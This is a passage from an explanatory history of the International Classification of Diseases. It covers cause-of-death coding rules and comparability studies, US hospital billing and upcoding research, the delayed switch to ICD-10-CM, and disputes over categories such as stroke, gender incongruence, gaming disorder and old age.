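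An office can also avoid a break by departing from the new rules. ICD-10 lets coders treat a vehicle accident as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate makes this explicit, and that rule reduced the count of American motor vehicle deaths by 15 per cent. The United States kept assuming that accidents on a highway or road involved a motor vehicle, which raised the comparability ratio from 0.8527 to 0.9754. This kept American figures comparable with earlier ones but probably made them less comparable with those of countries that followed the rule as written.

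### Which cause counts?

The biostatistician Raymond Pearl gave an example in 1940 of how hard it can be to name one cause of death. A woman with breast cancer has an operation for it, develops pneumonia and dies. Without the cancer she would not have had the operation, without the operation she would have lived longer, and without the pneumonia she might have been cured. Countries that use the same list of diseases could still disagree about which category to count her death under.

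In 1900, Bertillon proposed five rules for choosing which disease to count when a death certificate listed more than one. If one disease was a frequent complication of the other, clerks were to count the primary one, so measles with bronchopneumonia counted as measles. If the connection was uncertain, they were to count the more dangerous disease. He also preferred to count infectious diseases, because public health officials wanted complete figures on them. The conference never formally adopted his rules, and countries altered them to suit themselves. American clerks recorded their ruling on every combination so that they would decide it the same way next time. By 1914 they had made thousands of rulings, and the Census Bureau published them as an index.

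In 1929 the commission responsible for revising the list asked the Bureau to find out how far countries differed in choosing the primary cause of death. The Bureau prepared 1,032 medical certificates, each with two to five conditions, and asked national offices to choose the primary cause by their usual methods. Eighteen countries replied. On average they agreed in 57.5 per cent of cases, and agreement between pairs of countries ranged from about 32 to 90 per cent. They agreed most often about cancer, and much less often about anaemia, cerebral haemorrhage, diseases of the prostate and alcoholism. The Bureau had deliberately picked difficult certificates, so ordinary ones would have produced less disagreement, but international comparisons of death rates depended on both kinds.

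The sixth revision was meant to solve the problem by having the doctor identify the underlying cause of death. On a standard certificate, the doctor listed the immediate cause first, worked back to the underlying cause on the lowest line used, and recorded any other contributing conditions in a separate part. Coders were to accept that underlying cause unless the sequence made no sense or the ICD had a more informative category. WHO's 1948 regulations covered the certificate and the selection rules as well as the list of categories.

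The United States tested the new rules against its old ones shortly before this. Coders agreed more often when they applied the old rules to the main part of the certificate, and Moriyama and colleagues report that this method looked best overall. King would presumably have chosen the old rules, but the US office adopted the international ones because it wanted to teach doctors to fill in certificates properly, and could hardly do that while ignoring their opinion about the underlying cause.

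### Why shared rules were not enough

Later tests showed that offices following the same binding rules could still code the same death differently. In 1958 Canada, England and Wales, and the United States each contributed 2,000 death certificates, and all three offices coded all 6,000. They disagreed in many cases because they interpreted the rules differently or because of how doctors had reported the causes. Their representatives then reviewed the results with the WHO classification centre in London and agreed on interpretations.

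WHO's European office got less encouraging results when it sent 1,000 certificates in English to offices in Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The offices disagreed considerably with one another and with the London centre, in large part because coders had apparently ignored the ICD's instructions. In another comparison, using certificates from Denmark, Finland and Germany, coding differences had little effect on death rates for the most common kind of heart disease but an important effect on those for rheumatic heart disease, bronchitis and strokes.

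Another European study separated the disagreement due to doctors from that due to coders. Doctors in six countries filled in certificates from the same case histories of heart and circulatory disease, and their national offices then coded the certificates. The certificates varied more than the coding did, so for these diseases, better coding alone would not have addressed the larger source of disagreement.

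Starting with deaths in 1968, the United States used a computer program called ACME to select the underlying cause of death. A coder entered all the conditions on a certificate in a fixed format, and the program applied the ICD's rules. It could process more than 99 per cent of the records entered this way. Several western European countries adopted ACME in the 1980s. From 1993, a program called SuperMICAR accepted the doctor's own wording, but only in American English. Software still rejected about a fifth of the 1996 certificates in the study by Anderson and colleagues, in some cases because it did not recognise the doctor's terms.

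Moriyama and colleagues conclude that by about 2000 automated coding had made the figures more consistent within and between countries. It removed differences in judgement between coders, which had caused much of the trouble in the earlier tests. But it could not detect when a doctor had misjudged the cause of death, and it repeated its own errors in every record they affected. For instance, part of the apparent fall in viral hepatitis deaths under ICD-10 came from an error in the software's decision tables.

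### How often to revise

Automation meant that the rules took more work to change, because somebody had to reprogram the software each time. It also made differences between versions matter. WHO began updating ICD-10 every year in the late 1990s. By 2003, the ACME software already included many changes that WHO had not yet circulated. Two countries could therefore both say they used ICD-10 and still count the same death differently.

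People who study trends have good reasons to prefer rare revisions. Introducing ICD-10 in the United States took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists seven years. Small annual updates avoid work on that scale, but each one can still shift the figures. If five updates each add 2 per cent to a category, it grows by about 10 per cent with no extra deaths. A statistician can correct for this only if somebody has measured all five changes, and nobody is likely to pay for a large bridge-coding study to find a difference of 2 per cent.

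When the ICD is rarely revised, people who need current terms have to wait for them. The revision conference adopted ICD-9 in 1975, before the term "AIDS" existed, and the next revision did not come into force until 1993. Hospitals that index patients' records and insurers that pay for treatment also want finer distinctions than most death certificates can support, while analysts who study trends want broad categories that stay the same.

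WHO warned in ICD-10 that the classification was not suitable for indexing distinct clinical conditions and had limits as a basis for billing, but people continued to use it for both. By 2011, Moriyama and colleagues judged that administrative needs were increasingly driving changes to the ICD, while statisticians had to measure how each change affected their figures.

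## How did hospital billing come to govern a statistical classification?

American hospitals started using the ICD in the 1950s to find old patient records. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began calculating hospital payments from codes in an American version of the ICD. From then on, a change to a category could alter a hospital's income. The United States began coding deaths under ICD-10 in 1999, but it kept using a version of ICD-9 for medical bills until October 2015.

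### From filing system to price list

Hospitals index their records so that doctors can find, for example, every case of stomach ulcer from the past five years. In 1959 the American Hospital Association (AHA) and the association of medical record librarians compared the ICD with the American Medical Association's own nomenclature for this purpose. Moriyama and colleagues report that coders worked faster and more consistently with the ICD. Searches using the ICD also found more of the relevant records, but more irrelevant ones too, presumably because a classification puts similar diseases under one code.

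A study group asked for finer subdivisions of common diagnoses, codes for operations, and the removal of vague residual categories. Statisticians need the residual categories because many death certificates are vague, but a hospital has the patient's whole file. The US Public Health Service published an adaptation of ICD-7 with more detail for hospitals, and Sweden and Israel made their own. In 1965 the revision conference recommended that WHO write a hospital version that more countries could use. WHO never wrote one, and the Americans adapted ICD-8 themselves.

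Around that time the statistician Harold Dorn, who chaired an American subcommittee on the revision, asked whether one classification could be used for deaths, illness and hospital indexing. He thought the job would be much simpler if people first agreed on a classified list of diagnoses and then worked out how to use it for each purpose.

The 1975 conference tried another solution in ICD-9. Doctors care most about the condition they are treating, while statisticians counting deaths needed to know its cause. The conference therefore gave some diagnoses two codes, marking the cause with a dagger and the manifestation with an asterisk. Tuberculous meningitis kept its code under tuberculosis and gained a second one under diseases of the nervous system. Tables of deaths counted only the dagger code.

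American hospitals still wanted more detail. In 1979 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted ICD-9-CM, a "clinical modification", or national version of ICD-9 with added detail for hospital records and payment. It kept the overall structure of ICD-9 and had a separate volume of codes for hospital procedures, which the ICD itself does not cover. American officials updated it every year because hospitals could not wait ten years for new terms.

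### What one extra code is worth

Medicare's 1983 payment system set prices in advance, to hold down spending. It sorts each hospital stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a set of stays that should cost about the same to treat, and gives each group a weight based on average costs. In outline:

*payment = base rate × weight of the group*

Suppose a hospital has a base rate of $7,000 and admits a patient with pneumonia. If pneumonia without complications has a weight of 0.7, the hospital receives $4,900. If the coder adds acute respiratory failure, a major complication, the stay moves to a group with a weight of, say, 1.3, and the hospital receives $9,100. The extra code brings in $4,200, whatever this patient's treatment cost. (The figures are invented, and Medicare makes further adjustments, for instance for a hospital's location.)

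Upcoding means coding a patient into a group with a higher payment rate. It can be fraud, but it can also be accurate, because the higher payment gives hospitals a reason to record real complications they once left out.

Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, looked for upcoding where doctors often find two diagnoses hard to tell apart. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection than for pneumonia. They calculated the share of all admissions in these groups that hospitals put in the most expensive one. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status. It fell significantly after 1996, following bad publicity and lawsuits. These would not have changed which infections patients had, so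 much of the earlier rise probably came from coding.

Newer work suggests that the practice continued. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, used records from five states for 2011 to 2019, covering patients with every kind of insurance. Stays coded at the highest level of severity rose by 41 per cent. After adjusting for changes in the patients, their length of stay and the hospitals, Crespin and colleagues estimate that the rise would have been 13 per cent if coding habits had stayed the same. They associate the difference with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019. Some of the difference may be real illness that the records miss. But *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions*, a study of American hospital stays from 2012 to 2016, offers similar evidence. In 15 of the 20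 groups of diagnoses that accounted for the most payment, the share of stays with major complications grew without a matching rise in patients' other illnesses or in risk-adjusted deaths.

The effect seems weaker in Norway, where public hospitals receive only part of their money this way. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* compared pairs of groups for the same condition, one with complications and one without. Hospitals reported a larger share of cases as complicated where the price gap was larger, by about 4 percentage points for a gap of average size. But they did not change their coding when the gaps changed over time. In *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, the effect of price became very small once the researchers controlled for patients' characteristics, and it disappeared in the last five years of data. The researchers suggest that hospitals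 may have used up most of the opportunities by then. Hospitals have an incentive to upcode wherever a code affects the price, but how far they act on it depends on who owns them, who checks their claims and how much of their income is at stake.

Billing can distort medical statistics even when nobody is trying to earn more. On 1 January 2011, Medicare began letting hospitals list 24 secondary diagnoses on a claim, up from 9. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* measured an immediate rise of about 18 per cent in the average number of types of illness per patient, from 1.89 to roughly 2.24. The average rose because hospitals could list more diagnoses, not because patients had suddenly become sicker. As with the line added to American death certificates in 1989, bridge coding would not have detected the change.

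### Sixteen years on two revisions

From 1999 to 2015, the United States used ICD-9-CM codes for hospital bills and ICD-10 codes for national death statistics. When a patient died of pneumonia in an American hospital in 2005, for example, the bill might carry the code 486, while the death statistics recorded J18.9.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to choose standard codes for electronic transactions such as insurance claims. In 2000, HHS chose ICD-9-CM, although American statisticians were already coding deaths under ICD-10. HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2009) explains that the old codes were already widely used, so adopting them would cause less disruption than adopting new ones. The choice was sensible in the short run, but it helped prolong the use of ICD-9-CM, because insurers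 and hospitals could no longer change codes for these transactions until HHS changed the rule.

By then ICD-9-CM had about 16,000 codes for diagnoses and procedures, and many of its chapters were full. New codes had to go wherever there was space, so a heart procedure might end up in the chapter on eyes. In 2002 the AHA and another hospital federation, along with AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, wrote in support of two replacements: ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for hospital procedures.

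Cost estimates differed by a factor of about ten. In November 2003 the consulting firm Robert E. Nolan Company estimated that implementing ICD-10-CM would cost key parts of the industry $6 billion to $14 billion over two to three years (*Nolan Study Estimates $6 Billion-$14 Billion Price Tag to Implement ICD-10-CM*, 2003). The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS, had meanwhile asked the research organisation RAND for a study. The resulting report, Libicki and Brahmakulam's *The Costs and Benefits of Moving to the ICD-10 Code Sets* (2004), estimated the cost at $425 million to $1.2 billion and concluded that the benefits would probably be larger.

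The two studies differed partly on how many people the change would affect. RAND assumed that one doctor in ten would want training, or about 150,000, while Nolan assumed 754,000. Nolan also expected insurers and hospitals to renegotiate many if not all of their contracts, because these tied payment to the old codes. RAND thought they would mostly wait until the contracts came up for renewal. HHS later sided with Nolan on the doctors and with RAND on the contracts.

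The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, used the higher cost range. Its spokesman said in Healthcare Innovation's *ICD-10 Standards* that the association was not permanently opposed to ICD-10, but that the change was not worth "several billion to $14 billion over the next few years". Insurers would also need two or three years to rebuild their fraud-detection systems.

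HHS proposed a deadline in August 2008 and then moved it three times, the last time because Congress required it.

| Decision | Deadline for ICD-10 codes on claims |
|---|---|
| HHS proposal, 2008 | October 2011 |
| HHS final rule, 2009 | October 2013 |
| HHS postponement, 2012 | October 2014 |
| Act of Congress, 2014 | October 2015 |

The 2008 proposal drew 3,115 submissions, some of them irrelevant. An overwhelming majority of those who commented on the codes wanted the change, but most wanted it later than proposed. The largest group asked for October 2014, mostly in form letters from members of one professional association. Many insurers supported 2013 even though HHS thought they had the harder technical job, and HHS took their support as a sign that the date was reasonable.

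Some groups representing doctors and other providers then warned that they could not be ready by 2013 and that HHS risked serious problems with paying claims. HHS gave them another year. AHA, which had supported the new codes for a decade, told its members in *Administrative Simplification, Identifiers & Compliance Date Change for ICD-10 Final Rule* (2012) that it was "pleased" with the later date.

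After Congress intervened, HHS (2014) estimated that another year's delay would cost the industry between $1.1 billion and $6.8 billion. Even the low figure is close to the top of RAND's range for the cost of the whole change. Organisations that had prepared on time presumably had to keep old systems running and train people again. Bowman (2015), who represented the coders' professional association, told a House committee that the country was letting its health data deteriorate. The new codes finally came into use on 1 October 2015.

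### Was payment the cause?

The postponements account for only four of the sixteen years. Nearly ten years passed between the switch for deaths and HHS's first proposal in 2008, and that proposal allowed three more years for preparation. So any explanation of the delay has to cover the years when nobody had to switch as well as the dispute over the date.

The law explains some of the early difference. According to NCVHS (2024), WHO membership requires the United States to use a new revision for deaths, while using it for billing requires a separate American rule under HIPAA. But the law alone does not explain the delay, because HHS could have made such a rule in 2000, when it chose the old codes to avoid disruption.

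Another possible reason is the size of the new list. ICD-10-CM has about 68,000 diagnosis codes, while the ICD-10 that statisticians adopted in 1999 has about 8,000 categories. Many doctors' offices bill from a printed form of common diagnoses, and one commenter told HHS that converting a sample form had produced nine unusable pages. But in a 2003 field test, the AHA and the coders' association found that an office could convert its form in a few hours without making it longer.

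HHS also considered keeping ICD-9-CM and adding a digit or letter to each code. It concluded that changing computer systems to do this would cost nearly as much as changing them for the new procedure codes. Much of the computing cost therefore came from changing the format, regardless of the number of codes. Training costs depended more on the number of codes, but the number of people to train mattered at least as much. HHS allowed only eight hours of training for each doctor and still estimated a total of $1.04 billion.

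The number of parties that had to switch at the same time seems to explain more. Clinical laboratories asked for an exemption, and some pharmacies wanted an extra year. HHS refused, because a laboratory sends claims to many insurers and all of them had to read the same codes. The work also could not begin straight away, because the industry first had to install a new format for electronic claims.

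An earlier change partly tests this explanation. When the United States introduced new identification numbers for doctors and hospitals, one organisation saw 20 to 30 per cent of claims rejected. HHS attributed the problem to insurers that could not match the new numbers to the old ones. The senders and receivers of claims had trouble changing over together even though no disease category had changed.

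Any such failure was more costly when payments depended on the codes. A statistical office that miscodes a batch of deaths can correct the figures later, but a small practice may not be able to pay its staff while it waits for an insurer to process its claims. HHS estimated the cost of extra returned claims at $274 million to $1.1 billion. At some tribal health programmes, Medicare and Medicaid payments made up half the operating budget.

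Hospitals and device makers also stood to gain more from the change than doctors' offices did. The shortage of space was most urgent in the hospital procedure codes, and hospitals and device makers had good reason to want new ones, since a procedure without its own code is hard to price. Doctors' offices would keep using a different list for procedures, so they had to learn new diagnosis codes without that benefit. Some doctors doubted that they would gain much.

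Australia shows that payment by diagnosis does not have to cause a delay this long. Its hospitals began moving to an Australian modification of ICD-10 in 1998, when some states were already funding them through DRGs. Australia is smaller, and its public hospitals answer to state governments, which meant that far fewer independent organisations had to agree on a date. In the United States, payment linked thousands of organisations that had no common management.

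On the three-part test for lock-in, ICD-9-CM is a stronger case than any of the national lists of causes of death. Its users knew that its chapters were full. Replacements existed by 2003 at the latest, and most commenters in 2008 wanted them. A hospital that moved alone would have had claims go unpaid, a worse outcome than the small loss facing the first laboratory to leave list A in the earlier example. Users moved together only when a legal deadline required it, and they had some subsidy. The federal government offered to pay 90 per cent of what states spent on adapting their Medicaid systems, or about $270 million.

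The delay may have been justified in some years. HHS valued the benefits at $4.54 billion over 15 years. If Nolan's estimate of $6 billion or more was right, the benefits HHS could measure would not have covered the cost, and there was a reasonable case for waiting. If RAND was right, the country gave up several years of benefits to avoid a much smaller expense. The case for repeated postponement after 2009 is weaker, because by then much of the industry had started paying for the change.

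### National versions and the international list

Australia, Canada and Germany each have their own modification of ICD-10 (ICD-10-AM, ICD-10-CA and ICD-10-GM). Moriyama and colleagues write that Canada and Australia designed their adaptations around their own needs for payment and records, and Germany uses its version in its DRG system. These countries still use WHO's version for deaths, so the harm to international comparison is mainly in hospital statistics.

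If a national version only divides an ICD-10 category into smaller ones, a researcher can add the smaller categories back together, as readers could with Bertillon's three lists. This fails if a country has moved a condition to another category or updated its version at a different time. Adding categories together also cannot correct for differences in payment rules. If one country pays more for pneumonia with respiratory failure and another does not, the first will probably record more respiratory failure, even if both use the same code for it.

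American billing also influenced the ICD itself. ICD-10, the revision in which WHO warned about billing, adopted many of the codes added in ICD-9-CM, which was used for billing. It grew to about 8,000 categories, from nearly 5,000 in ICD-9. The 1989 conference that approved ICD-10 also asked WHO to consider updating it between revisions, largely to suit users other than statisticians.

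## How have governments, professions and patients contested the categories?

From 2009 to 2017, neurologists tried to get stroke moved from one chapter of the ICD to another because they believed the chapter affected who received money and training. Some patients have asked WHO to delete categories that classified them as ill, while others have wanted to keep a category because insurers would not pay for treatment without one. Governments have backed adding a new chapter. WHO has usually settled these disputes with a compromise. Evidence has seldom changed a category unless an organised group was pressing for the change.

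### Stroke

Neurologists and WHO's statisticians agreed that a stroke happens when a blocked or burst blood vessel damages part of the brain, but they disagreed about how to classify it. The statisticians wanted to group stroke by its cause, in the blood vessels, while the neurologists wanted to group it by the organ it harms.

The neurologists say that stroke entered the circulatory chapter with ICD-7 in 1955, and WHO used the same date in its reply to them. Moriyama and colleagues date the move to the 1965 conference, which approved ICD-8. The later date is probably right, because Moriyama was a delegate at both conferences and the 1955 conference made only essential changes. ICD-10 returned transient ischaemic attacks, or "mini-strokes", to the nervous system chapter, separating them from full strokes.

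About 15 million people a year have a stroke, so moving it between chapters changes each chapter's total substantially. The neurologist Günther Deuschl notes that many countries allocate resources partly based on health statistics. He also hoped the move would make it evident that neurologists should treat stroke patients. In a *Lancet* letter republished by the World Federation of Neurology (2017), two of WHO's neurology advisers blamed the old placement for delays in funding stroke care and training staff. They gave no figures, and they also attributed the neglect to a past belief that stroke was untreatable.

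Their argument about consistency was stronger. When a blocked vessel damages the bowel, a kidney or an eye, the ICD lists the damage under that organ. WHO's statisticians replied that the cause and acute phase of stroke were "clearly vascular", and that they needed new figures to be comparable with those from earlier decades.

The neurology advisory group that WHO set up in 2009, chaired by Raad Shakir, wanted stroke moved from the circulatory chapter to the nervous system chapter. Cardiologists agreed in 2011, and a draft of ICD-11 reproduced in *Rare diseases in ICD11* listed stroke under both chapters. Listing it twice could not settle the dispute, because tables of deaths use only one of the two chapters. In September 2016 the statisticians chose the circulatory chapter. Shakir explains in *Stroke* that clinicians could only advise, so they appealed to governments as "the ultimate power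 in the WHO structure". The health ministries of Russia, Austria and New Zealand supported them, and the Russian minister was herself a neurologist. Both sides met for a day in Geneva that December. In March 2017, after consulting its statistical advisers again, WHO moved stroke to the nervous system chapter.

Deuschl does not know which action led WHO to change its decision. But the medical evidence can hardly have changed in six months, while the political pressure had grown greatly.

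Moving a whole group of diseases to another chapter does little harm to the record of that group. Researchers can still compare strokes in 2010 with strokes in 2030, and can correct the chapter totals by adding stroke to one and subtracting it from the other. ICD-11's change to the definition of stroke will be harder to correct for. ICD-10 counted an attack as a stroke only if the symptoms lasted at least 24 hours or the patient died. ICD-11 also counts shorter attacks if a brain scan shows damage. *National impact of ICD-11 stroke reclassification on projected incidence* (Pantoja-Ruiz, Emmett and colleagues, 2026) projects that this will add about 4.2 per cent to recorded strokes in the United Kingdom, or 2,771 cases a year. A study in Geneva, where nearly every patient had an MRI scan, found an increase of 18.3 per cent. Countries with more scanners will therefore record more strokes under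 the same definition.

### Homosexuality

ICD-6 listed homosexuality among mental disorders, as a form of sexual deviation. ICD-8 gave it its own code, which ICD-9 kept. People used such classifications to justify "corrective" therapies (Robles, Real and Reed, 2021, *Depathologizing Sexual Orientation and Transgender Identities in Psychiatric Classifications*).

The first major reversal came in December 1973, when the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the association's own manual of mental disorders. According to the historical review *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, gay and lesbian activism was the most important catalyst. The association's committee on nomenclature also had to define mental disorder, and settled on conditions that regularly cause distress or generally impair social functioning. It concluded that homosexuality alone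 did neither. Some psychiatrists and psychoanalysts objected that the association had simply given in to gay pressure.

ICD-9 still had the old code in 1975. The ICD dropped homosexuality much later, in ICD-10, which was approved in 1990 and stated that sexual orientation by itself was not a disorder. But ICD-10 also introduced a group of codes, F66, for problems associated with sexual orientation or gender identity, including one for people who wished their orientation were different. The American association had made a similar compromise when it removed homosexuality, and had already dropped the resulting diagnosis from its manual in 1987.

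A WHO working group reviewed these leftover codes for ICD-11. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014) reports that a search of three databases found no publications on two of the main diagnoses. The last peer-reviewed reference to the third, under its older name, dated from 1995. No member state routinely reported the codes to WHO. Gay and bisexual people reported more distress than heterosexual people, which research linked to rejection and discrimination. Under the ICD's own rules, social deviance or conflict alone was not a mental disorder.

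Some people argued for keeping the F66 codes because a diagnosis might save a defendant from execution in countries where sex between people of the same sex could be punishable by death. The working group knew of six such countries but could not establish that anyone had ever used this defence. It recommended deleting all the F66 codes, and ICD-11 has no category that depends on sexual orientation.

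### Gender incongruence

Transgender people faced a harder choice, because many needed a diagnosis to get treatment. ICD-9 introduced "transsexualism" as a mental disorder, and ICD-10 kept it. Campaign groups, some professional organisations and the European Parliament wanted the diagnosis taken out of the mental disorders chapter because of the stigma. But if WHO had removed it from the ICD altogether, insurers and public health systems that required a diagnosis could have refused to pay for hormones or surgery.

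Opponents argued that if a condition was a mental disorder, the proper response to stigma was to fight it, not to take the condition out of the mental disorders chapter. WHO's field studies therefore tested whether transgender people's distress came from the condition itself. Researchers in Mexico City interviewed 250 transgender adults at a public clinic and found that rejection and violence predicted distress better than features of gender incongruence did. Robles and colleagues report that other studies agreed, and that requiring distress for a diagnosis did not help identify people seeking medical treatment. Reed worked on the revision at WHO, so this account is partly an insider's defence of it.

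WHO renamed the condition "gender incongruence", stopped classifying it as a mental disorder, and moved it to a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. This kept a code that could be used to bill for care. The American Psychiatric Association could not do the same, because its manual contains only mental disorders. It renamed the condition "gender dysphoria" and still required distress or impairment for a diagnosis.

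People who would live with the new gender incongruence category disagreed about where the ICD should put it. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood*, a survey of transgender people, their relatives and healthcare providers, found that Dutch and Flemish respondents preferred a separate chapter on sexual and gender health. The other popular choice was a Z code, which the ICD uses for people who seek health services without having a disorder.

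The category for children divided people more sharply. Children do not receive hormones or surgery before puberty, so critics thought the diagnosis would bring stigma with little benefit. WHO's working group replied that a code would preserve access to psychological support and help at school. In *Gender Incongruence of Childhood*, a survey of 628 people in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom, 42.9 per cent of transgender respondents thought the diagnosis should leave the ICD if it left the mental health chapter, while 33.6 per cent thought it should stay. WHO kept it but required signs to last two years, so that doctors would not diagnose children merely for dressing or playing in unusual ways. Baleige, Guernut and Denis (2022), in *Impact of Depsychopathologization of Transgender and Gender Diverse Individuals in ICD-11*, complain that transgender communities took no active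 part in the revision, although WHO consulted them.

### Gaming disorder

The argument over video games was about whether to add a category. ICD-11 defines gaming disorder as a pattern, usually lasting at least 12 months, in which a person cannot control their gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and activities, and continues despite the harm it does. A diagnosis could help compulsive players get treatment, but it could also label enthusiastic players as ill.

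WHO spent four years consulting on gaming disorder. According to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, an article in WHO's *Bulletin*, supporters of the category included members of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists and the addiction division of the American Psychological Association. The games industry objected, as did some academics and mental health professionals. The industry had a commercial interest, but the academics' objections deserve separate consideration.

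In 2017, Espen Aarseth and other researchers argued that the evidence for gaming disorder was poor, and that researchers had borrowed its criteria from gambling and drug use and did not agree on how to assess it. They also expected an official category to lock research into confirming it. Other critics suggested that heavy gaming might be a way of coping with depression or anxiety, in which case doctors should treat the underlying problem.

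Supporters conceded that many of the studies were weak, but argued that shared criteria would make better research possible because teams were measuring problem gaming in different ways. They added that people often have two disorders at once, so a depressed patient could also have a gaming disorder. Some cited brain-imaging studies that showed similarities with gambling addiction, and others warned that insurers might not pay for treatment without a code. They answered the charge of locking in research by pointing out that the ICD is regularly revised.

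This last reply is not very reassuring, since the F66 codes stayed in the ICD for nearly thirty years. But researchers largely ignored those codes, which shows that a category need not shape research. Gaming disorder probably carries more risk of this kind, since it already has clinics, questionnaires and an active research field.

The American Psychiatric Association had put a similar diagnosis in its manual in 2013, but only as a condition for further study. WHO went further by listing gaming disorder beside gambling disorder. It also added "hazardous gaming" for risky play that falls short of a disorder, so that doctors don't have to call every worrying case an illness. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, describe a continuing debate over whether the diagnosis is valid and whether it applies across cultures.

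### Traditional medicine

ICD-11 has a chapter for diagnoses from traditional medicine, such as patterns of qi, which practitioners understand as a vital energy. Supporters of the chapter wanted statistics on care that millions of people use, while critics feared that a WHO code would make unproven treatments look respectable.

The states behind the chapter already had their own classifications. *Pattern Classification in Kampo Medicine*, which deals mainly with Japan's traditional medicine, reports that China drew on its 1995 national standard in drafting the chapter. Korea drew on a list already in its national version of the ICD. Payment mattered too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Traditional Medicine in China, Korea, and Japan*, found that insurance in China and Korea fully covered acupuncture. These countries had spent years preparing the chapter before the wider public noticed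 it. WHO's office for the Western Pacific had begun standardising terms in 2004 and collected 3,259 of them from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese medicine, according to *Incorporation of complementary and traditional medicine in ICD-11*.

The two sides offered evidence on different questions. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and data gaps in traditional medicine*, argue that without standard codes, officials cannot know how people use traditional treatments, what they cost or what harm they do. This argument applies even if none of the treatments work. Editorials in *Nature* and *Scientific American* objected that including the traditional medicine chapter conflicted with WHO's usual reliance on evidence, and accused the Chinese government of pushing for it to help a very large industry.

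WHO made the chapter supplementary and optional for countries, and it recommends recording the chapter's codes alongside a conventional diagnosis. The codes do not apply to causes of death, so they do not affect the mortality series. WHO also says that the chapter is not a judgment or endorsement of the scientific validity of any traditional practice.

*Duagnosis*, a 2026 paper on combining traditional and conventional diagnosis, mentions WHO's disclaimer but still treats inclusion in the ICD as a sign that these systems are organised enough to deserve formal classification. This is close to what the critics feared. In February 2025 WHO expanded the optional chapter with a second module, for Ayurveda and related systems from South Asia.

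### Old age

ICD-10 has a code for "senility", which also covers "old age". Statisticians who study causes of death often call it a "garbage code", because they can't tell from it what killed someone. For ICD-11, WHO proposed replacing the heading with "old age".

Zhavoronkov and Bhullar (2015) wanted to go much further. In *Classifying aging as a disease in the context of ICD-11*, they proposed a detailed set of codes for ageing as a treatable disease, which they expected to attract research money and support new business models. Zhavoronkov worked at Insilico Medicine, a drug developer, and Bhullar at the drug maker Novartis.

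Specialists in the care of older people also objected to WHO's more modest change. In *Old age and the new ICD-11*, the Latin American Academy of Medicine for Older Persons argued in 2021 that many old people have no health problem, so the ICD should not list old age among symptoms and abnormal findings. The Academy preferred terms such as "frailty" or "loss of intrinsic capacity", which describe a decline in what a person can do.

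WHO withdrew the heading "old age" after protests from many groups, as *Intensive care of the very old* recounts. It kept the code under a new heading, "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", which is close to the Academy's wording. WHO also has an optional code, "ageing-related", that doctors can attach to another diagnosis. The Academy published its objection after the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 but before it took effect in January 2022, so few records can have used the old heading.

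After the wording changed, Mendoza-Núñez and Mendoza-Soto still argued in *Is Aging a Disease?* (2024) that WHO should remove ageing from its disease codes entirely because classifying it as a disease encourages discrimination.

### What moved a category

Better evidence could have settled only some of these disputes. No experiment can show whether a table should group strokes by cause or by the organ they damage. Researchers could test where transgender people's distress came from, but the result mattered only because psychiatrists already defined mental disorder partly by distress. The dispute over old age was mostly about values, since nobody denied that bodies decline. The dispute over gaming disorder was the most factual. Better studies could show whether compulsive play is a separate illness, but WHO decided before researchers agreed.

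Organised professions had an advantage because WHO appointed their members to its advisory groups, but the neurologists still needed help from ministries when WHO's statisticians overruled them. Patients usually had less direct access. State backing probably mattered most for traditional medicine, where governments could supply ready-made lists as well as political support.

Some compromises lasted better than others. Rewording the old-age category was easy because hardly any data had been recorded under it. Moving gender incongruence to another chapter reduced one harm of the label without cutting off payment for care. The F66 codes made it easier to remove homosexuality from ICD-10, but they left WHO with diagnoses that almost nobody used.

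Gender incongruence is the category in these disputes that most clearly depends on an installed base. Insurers' rules tie payment to a code, so even patients who dislike the diagnosis have a reason to keep it. The survival of the F66 codes does not pass the test for lock-in, because removing them would not have caused comparable disruption. They seem to have lasted mainly because WHO took until 2019 to replace ICD-10.

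## Has ICD-11 made revision easier?

WHO can now change the ICD much faster than countries can adopt a new revision. It publishes updates every year, and it gave countries a code for COVID-19 while the disease was still new. ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, but nearly five years later Germany has no date for using it officially, and American hospitals still bill with a version of ICD-10.

### Updates and empty codes

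In the late 1990s, WHO began updating ICD-10 every year, so it could add new diseases without waiting for the next revision. A standing committee reviewed the proposals. It released small changes annually but larger ones only every third year, because the larger changes could disrupt the statistics.

These updates probably made long gaps between revisions easier to tolerate. The dates in WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* show that the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-8, ICD-9 and ICD-10 at intervals of 10, 10 and 14 years, and ICD-11 in 2019, 29 years after ICD-10. Updates could add a disease or clarify a rule, but bigger changes, such as the new chapter on sexual health, had to wait for the next revision.

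ICD-10 also had spare codes for emergencies. WHO had left U00 to U49 empty for new diseases of uncertain cause, and it assigned U07.1 to laboratory-confirmed COVID-19. American hospitals could bill with that code from 1 April 2020, less than three months after scientists identified the virus. They could adopt it quickly because it fitted the existing format and didn't require moving another disease.

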